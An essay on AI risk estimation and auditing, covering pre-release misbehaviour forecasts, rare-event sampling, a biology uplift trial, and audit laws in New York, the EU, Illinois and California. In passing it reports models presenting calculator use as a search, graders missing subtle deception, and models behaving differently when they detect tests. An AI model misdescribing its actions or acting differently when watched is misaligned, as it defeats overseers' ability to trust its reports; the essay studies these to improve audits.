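An auditor can often learn more by choosing better prompts than by sending more of them, for example by using prompts that people actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before it releases a model. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers becomes the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. The same grader later checks real conversations with the released model, so OpenAI can see how accurate the forecast was.

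OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that its forecasts for several GPT-5 models were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they calculate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

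The forecasts were most useful when rates of misbehaviour changed. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, they were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

These accuracy figures only compare one of OpenAI's measurements with another. If the grader misses some subtle kind of deception, it does so both before and after the release, and the forecast still looks accurate. The sample also excludes conversations from business customers, API developers and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

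Outside auditors can't see those conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of donated conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of misalignment rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This accuracy is surprisingly good, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and many are very short.

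The method's errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of failure related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, than for the other categories. The break-ins of 2026 all involved models working as agents, so public chat data is least reliable for the kind of behaviour that caused them.

Samples of real conversations also contain too few of the rarest failures to measure how often they happen. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

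#### Making failures more likely

For rarer failures, an auditor can make the model fail more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity so that it becomes more willing to give harmful answers. They collect answers from the altered model and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this answer ÷ probability that the altered model writes it

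estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the harmful answers ÷ number of answers collected

Suppose the altered model writes 500 answers, of which 250 are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (250 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the auditor had collected 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

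In experiments by Angell and colleagues, this approach matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. The experiments covered only small open-weight models that answered single questions without writing out their reasoning first.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of importance sampling that searches for inputs that trigger failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest failures, the search often finds no such input and the estimated probability drops to zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

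In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur without building a second model. They have the original model start many answers, and at intervals they shift effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

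#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with the behaviour they are worried about. Even prompts that the model nearly always refuses usually have a small probability of producing that behaviour.

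They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If you write each probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by about the same fraction with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works with probability 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast continues like this:

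| Number of prompts | Probability that the worst one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.7, or about one in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.8, or about one in 60 |

In this example, an auditor who took one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures. The forecast would still show that a deployment with 100,000 prompts was likely to include one that caused a failure about once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

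One study tested whether a small set of prompts can predict the worst result in a much larger set, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

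A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far better than no estimate for a failure that never appeared in the test. The bigger concern is the assumption that deployment prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, for example by changing their approach after a refusal. In most of their experiments, they also measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, because checking every useful answer would have taken much more computation.

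### From bad output to harm

All these methods estimate how often a model gives a bad answer. Sometimes that is nearly the same as measuring harm, as with the Grok images or a racially biased hiring decision. But many harms occur only if someone acts on the answer and succeeds.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Because the trial compared the models with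 internet access alone, it measured at least one component of marginal risk.

Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%) actually did, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

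The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

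The interval is so wide because few people finished the harder tasks. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. That would be expensive, since each participant needs weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

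The trial gives some evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it doesn't show that the models were safe. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Newer models could give more help. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

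An estimate of harm combines the uncertainty at each step. Suppose an auditor's figures for the rate of dangerous answers and the chance that such an answer leads to damage are each accurate to within a factor of three. The estimate of total harm could then be wrong by a factor of nine, even if the auditor knows exactly how many people use the model.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

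An accurate audit result can stop being true because developers adjust their models between releases. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. An audit on release day could therefore be out of date within weeks, even though the product still has the same name.

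Open-weight models raise a different problem because many companies run the same model for their customers and some alter it, for example by storing the weights with less numerical precision to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from outside. They send the same 20 to 25 prompts to a company's service and to a reference copy of the model, collect an average of ten answers to each prompt from both, and compare the answers character by character. If answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the service is probably running something different.

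Researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar.

More services may have been altered than the test found. In simulations, it caught a typical alteration 77% of the time when comparing the model's tokens directly, but it was less sensitive with the plain text that commercial services return. A difference means that an audit of Meta's original may not apply to the service, not that the service is more dangerous. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

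*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looks at wider differences between companies that host the same open-weight models. It finds enough variation that an auditor should record the host as well as the model's name, though it doesn't claim to establish whether the hosts all run identical weights.

An auditor could also use Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to monitor a closed model without a reference copy, by saving a set of answers on the day of the audit and comparing them with new ones every week. This would probably detect a change that affected ordinary answers, but it could easily miss one that affected only rare, dangerous requests.

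A developer could also recognise auditors' accounts and give them a safer version of the product. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer doing this. Auditors can check for it by also opening ordinary customer accounts and using the same statistical test to see whether both kinds of account get the same model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so results from realistic conversations are more trustworthy than results from obvious tests.

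### Comparing the errors

Training compute is much easier to measure than harm, but it is also much further removed from harm.

| What someone estimates | Reported error or uncertainty | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, by the developer | Within 30%, under the EU's guidelines | Capability, safeguards, use and consequences |
| Training compute, by outsiders using benchmark scores | A factor of 2.2 on average | The same |
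| Rate of bad answers, from a company's recent conversations | A factor of 1.5 in the median case, and 21 in the worst case for GPT-5.4 | What people do with the answers, and failures the grader misses |
| Rate of bad answers, from public conversations | A factor of about 3 on average, and far more for agentic work | The same |
| Danger of the worst prompt in a large deployment | Within a factor of ten for 86% of misuse forecasts in one test | Attackers who adapt, and what they do with the answers |
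| Effect of AI on novices' success at a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 | Intent, materials, trained attackers and newer models |

Some errors in the table are averages and others are ranges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a regulator can enforce a numerical limit on compute more easily than one on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a British rule for nuclear plants, under which a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Suppose AI had the same limits and an auditor estimated a model's risk at one in 100,000, but could be off by a factor of ten either way. The true risk could then be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, which is the whole range between the two limits.

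Even with a perfect count of training compute, a regulator would learn very little about harm. Exact figures for Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, for example, wouldn't show which one people were using to commit fraud.

An audit becomes more accurate with more conversations, better graders and deeper access, at least for failures that happen every day, such as bad answers to suicidal users. For a biological attack, an auditor can estimate how often a model gives dangerous help and run trials to test whether that help works, but can't measure how often an attack follows.

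## Enforcing thresholds and enforcing audits

To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator has to find out which companies have trained very large models. Enforcing an audit law takes more work, because someone has to decide what auditors should look for, get them access to the company and its models, judge what they report, and make the company fix the problems they find.

### Finding large training runs

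Regulators can learn about a training run from the developer, from whoever supplied the computers, or from outside estimates. The laws rely mainly on developers. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission. Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every year from January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

A developer concealing a training run above the American threshold would have to hide a lot of hardware. Using 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation would take about 26,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Few companies can get that many, and those that can have suppliers and staff who know about it. Reaching the EU's threshold in the same time takes only about 2,600, which many more companies could rent. A developer could also do the pre-training with one cloud company and the reinforcement learning with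 another, so that neither knew the total.

Outside estimates are useful mainly as tip-offs. Because they can be far off, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 would give the Commission good reason to request records from a developer that has reported nothing, but an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 would not. Employees can also report a hidden run, and the Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against staff who disclose violations.

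All this takes few staff. But a regulator can't tell from a list of large developers whether any of their models is dangerous, so most of the enforcement work is in enforcing the duties that come with the threshold. In Illinois, those duties include an audit.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The longest experience with a law requiring audits of AI comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must pay an independent auditor to check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

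impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws.

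For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count that is consistent with this, of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool on the same applicants and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so a missing audit might mean the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor, or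 has an audit and is hiding it. The study calls this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since bad results could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

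Even a willing employer may struggle to get a good audit. Most employers lease their tools from software companies, which hold the training data and which the city has no power to regulate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff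 hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints were supposed to reveal violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

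All 32 companies had published audits, so these problems occurred among employers that had at least tried to comply. The review gives no rate for the majority of employers, which had not published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violators without a complaint. Because the department doesn't look for violations, its lack of evidence is weak reassurance. It may also disagree with the Comptroller about its powers. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, whereas *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such investigatory power.

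New York's experience suggests that audit laws are hard to enforce when they depend on how a company uses a model, because the company may be the only one that knows. A compute threshold avoids that problem, since the compute used to train a model doesn't depend on how much weight users give its answers. But legislators could also fix the problem within an audit law by covering every tool that scores applicants and requiring employers to register the ones they use.

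### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to argue about whether they are covered, because coverage depends on their number of users. The Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). Under Article 37, the companies must pay for the audit. They cannot hire an auditor that has sold them other services related to the audit in the previous year, use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row, or make the fee depend on the result.

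The auditor checks compliance with the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. This goes further than Local Law 144, which lets an employer publish a bad result and do nothing, but the platform can still reject a recommendation.

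The European Commission decides separately whether to investigate. In December 2023, it opened the case that led to X's €120 million fine. Platforms published their first audits under the Digital Services Act almost a year later, so those audits can't have prompted the case. The Commission has its own investigators, though annual audits may still help it choose its next case.

### The EU's powers over AI models

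The Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

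A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation, which gives it leverage that outside researchers lack when developers refuse them access.

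Training compute still affects what the Commission can examine. The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is classified as having them, either because of its training compute or because the Commission has designated it.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers yet. It has had them for only a few months, so this is weak evidence of how it will use them.

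### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 originally included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records little opposition to the Illinois bill, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

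The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the act and to assess its internal controls. From the same date, the act requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor will therefore mainly check whether the company followed its own plan, which is a process audit that a company can pass even if the plan is bad.

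The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act exempts some of this information from the state's freedom of information law, so the public may not be able to get the redacted parts.

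Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a violation, including failure to have the audit done, at $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. These sums are small for the developers that must be audited, which all take in more than $500 million a year. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. The developer's reputation and the higher penalties for repeat violations probably matter more than the first fine.

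The act sets few requirements for who can do the audits. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. James and Chase Malackowski point out, in an opinion article carried by The Korea Times, that the act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. It forbids a developer to hire an auditor if the two share a financial interest. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis think such relationships would disqualify them. That seems uncertain, since a research relationship isn't always a financial one, but METR's free use of OpenAI's models shows how hard it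 may be to tell the two apart. The Malackowskis have an interest of their own, because they founded a company that sells AI assurance.

### California's rules for auditors

California started from the other side, with laws about auditors and no duty to hire one. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. From 2029, nobody will be able to sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. As an article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) explains, registered auditors may not:

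- take a job if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair their objectivity;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past year.

Auditors must describe in their reports the limits of the audit, its results and any repairs the company needs to make. They must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help someone investigate an audit that later turned out to be wrong. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

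SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, under which an auditor that shows the state it has expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organisation. The attraction for developers is that if someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much weight judges will give it. Developers would have no reason to volunteer if judges gave it too little, but giving it too much could protect a company that hired a lenient auditor.

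Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. The order requires the state to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

The order also asked experts for stronger proposals by 16 November, and Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California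 AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) observes that the shutdown requirement brings back an idea from SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further proposals. The state would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or expertise. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is harder to check than a training total. A cloud company can see that a customer's processors are busy but may not know whether the customer is using them to answer the public's questions or to design the next model.

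The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. They leave out automated discrimination, job loss and children's mental health, so they would do little about many of the harms that critics of compute thresholds care about most. The experts argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms later. Licensing and independence rules may help with that, but auditing hiring decisions requires different data and skills from auditing biological risks.

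None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. California can also act without auditors. In the week of the announcement, its attorney general sued OpenAI to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

### The White House Accord

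On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on controlling frontier AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

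The board committee is a useful addition, because directors might delay a profitable release when managers wouldn't. But the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A company could choose its own auditor, receive a bad report and keep it secret without violating the accord. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

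### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all the arrangements now in place, the company under examination can choose its auditor, and it normally pays.

| Arrangement | Must a company have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if it uses a covered hiring tool | The employer | Publication; no duty to repair under this law |
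| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest platforms | The platform | A plan for repairs, or reasons for refusing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer | Publication; possible penalties for violating the act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | The report must describe repairs; courts may consider the audit |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | The company | The board committee should ensure repairs |
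| California's November recommendations | Yes, if they become law | Possibly the state | Loss of compliance, or a shutdown order in an emergency |

Supporters of licensed private auditors think this can work under proper supervision. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of the idea in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has a similar proposal. Government would set the level of safety it wants, license private organisations to verify it, and revoke the licence of any that failed to do so. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that separating the technical work from the political decisions would protect the facts from politics. Competition between auditors should also encourage them to develop better tests. The National Law Review makes the related argument that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful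 longer than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes quickly.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that auditors would compete to be quick, cheap and lenient. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank went to another that would. The agencies had government approval, as the new auditors would. An agency that was too strict lost business immediately, whereas the punishment for being too generous came years later and was never large enough to threaten the firm.

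A simple calculation shows when an auditor gains by being lenient:

chance that a strict report loses the client × value of that client's future work > chance of punishment for a lenient report × cost of the punishment

Suppose a developer's future work is worth $5 million to an auditor, and a strict report would create a 30% chance of losing that work. A strict report would then cost the auditor $1.5 million on average. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Even if a lenient report were certain to bring a fine of that size, it would cost the auditor less than a strict one.

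The risk of losing a licence could change the result. If the licence were worth $20 million, leniency would become unprofitable once the chance of losing it exceeded 7.5%. A regulator might achieve that by repeating one audit in ten, if the repeat reliably exposed lenient work and officials were willing to revoke licences. They might not be. According to Scholl, governments chose not to destroy large accounting firms because so few would have been left, and AI has even fewer experienced auditors.

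AI audits differ from credit ratings in some ways that make the problem worse. People who bought wrongly rated loans eventually lost money, which exposed the errors, but a poor audit of catastrophic risk could go years without any event exposing it. Scholl also expects some customers to prefer AI from a developer with a lenient auditor, because they want the extra features and other people bear much of the risk. The comparison is less worrying for failures that occur every day, such as bad advice to suicidal users, because a regulator can run the same tests and check whether the auditor reported the results honestly.

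Some evidence suggests that evaluators are already under pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had described being careful for the same reason, and she wondered what they were leaving out.

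One remedy is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists and Anthropic both support this. California's four experts want the state to consider another remedy, in which state officials assign auditors to companies. Hadfield, a leading advocate of private auditors, was one of the four and backed their report, even though this remedy would give companies less choice of auditor.

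If the regulator assigned auditors to developers, auditors would have almost no fear of losing a client. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. But the regulator could give more work to auditors whose findings held up when someone repeated their audits, so auditors would compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. This seems better, provided the regulator can tell good audits from bad ones. New York City's department couldn't have done this, since it found one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

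### Capacity and cost

Audits are affordable for the largest developers. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. A startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 6% of it on a limited audit, even at Brundage and colleagues' low estimate of $300,000.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. If ten developers each needed a year-round team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would occupy 60 specialists, and regulators would need others to check the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in its guidelines that evaluating AI properly takes experts in fields as different as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who worked on the guidelines, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy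 the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done just for show. Both could be right. A law that requires only an annual report invites minimal work, but companies would find it harder to comply just for show if the law gave auditors access and made companies fix faults.

Governments also need money to supervise auditors. Illinois can charge large frontier developers fees to pay for administering its act, so it may avoid the shortage that New York City's department described. California's experts proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, but they would spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than on checking audits.

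Auditors also need standards that keep up with the models. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed audit standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. For example, standards written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which made language models carry out multi-step plans, a use that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't anticipated. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board, like accounting's, to keep revising the methods and to include people whom AI systems have harmed.

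Professions like AI auditing take time to build. The Malackowskis compare it with electrical safety testing, which an insurance investigator began in a Chicago laboratory in 1894 because faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from when its act was signed to when its audit duty begins. California's deadline for its auditor registry falls one month before the Illinois duty begins.

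## Using compute to choose which models to audit

Experienced auditors are scarce, so a regulator has to choose which models they examine. Heim and Koessler would use training compute to make that choice and evaluations to decide what those models' developers must do.

### The two-stage design

Heim and Koessler want the cost of a duty to match the quality of the evidence behind it. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore bring duties that are cheap or that a developer can later drop. Capability tests cost more and reveal more, so a bad result can justify an expensive duty, such as delaying a release. A model would go through four steps:

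1. The developer estimates the training compute and notifies the regulator if it exceeds the threshold.
2. The developer takes a few precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.
3. The developer or an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous capabilities and assesses its risks.
4. If the model turns out to pose little risk, the developer can drop the precautions. If its capabilities exceed a set limit, the developer must add safety measures before going ahead.

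The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does.

Someone still has to set the capability limit in the last step. Koessler and colleagues would start from the risk that society will accept, such as a maximum probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. Analysts would then identify the ways a model could lead to that harm and estimate how capable a model could become before the risk was too high. Because such estimates are unreliable, they would inform the limit but not determine it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seemed to neglect how likely that harm was, which can make the limits too strict.

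Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. They want rules for hiring, education and public services to depend on how people use a system, and rules on copyright and privacy to cover all general-purpose models. This addresses part of the critics' complaint, because a rule about hiring would cover an unfair hiring tool. Their approach doesn't help with a small model that is good at hacking, since no rule about a particular use would lead an auditor to it.

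The threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention the option of setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that run were Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would be just above it and Kimi K2.5 far below. This rule would keep the auditors' list short and focused on frontier models, but the threshold would rise with the largest run even if dangerous capabilities required less compute over time.

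### What a filter saves

An example shows how much a filter can save and what it can miss. Suppose developers release 1,000 new models in a year, and ten are dangerous. Suppose also that an audit catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Approach | Audits | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every model | 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Good filter, which passes 40 models, 8 of them dangerous | 40 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
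| Weak filter, which passes 40 models, 4 of them dangerous | 40 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Auditing every model takes 960 more audits than using the good filter and catches 1.8 more dangerous models, or one for every 533 extra audits. It also produces many more false alarms, so only about 15% of the models it flags are dangerous, compared with 82% under the good filter.

With the weak filter, auditing every model catches 5.4 more dangerous models for the same 960 extra audits, or about 178 audits for each additional dangerous model caught. If the filter picked 40 models at random, that number would fall to 111.

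These numbers can change which policy is better. At $300,000 per audit, the low estimate from Brundage and colleagues, auditing every model instead of only those the filter selects costs $160 million per additional dangerous model caught if the filter is good, and $53 million if it is weak. Suppose a dangerous model that escapes the audit has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If we ignore the cost of false alarms, auditing every model would then be worth the money only if the filter were weak. The case for a compute filter therefore depends on how well compute still separates dangerous models from safe ones, and recent efficiency gains have made it less reliable for this.

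A regulator might not notice the filter getting worse. If it audited a random 50 of the 960 models below the threshold, it would have about a 9% chance of catching a dangerous one with a good filter and a 25% chance with a weak filter. In both cases, it would most likely find no dangerous models.

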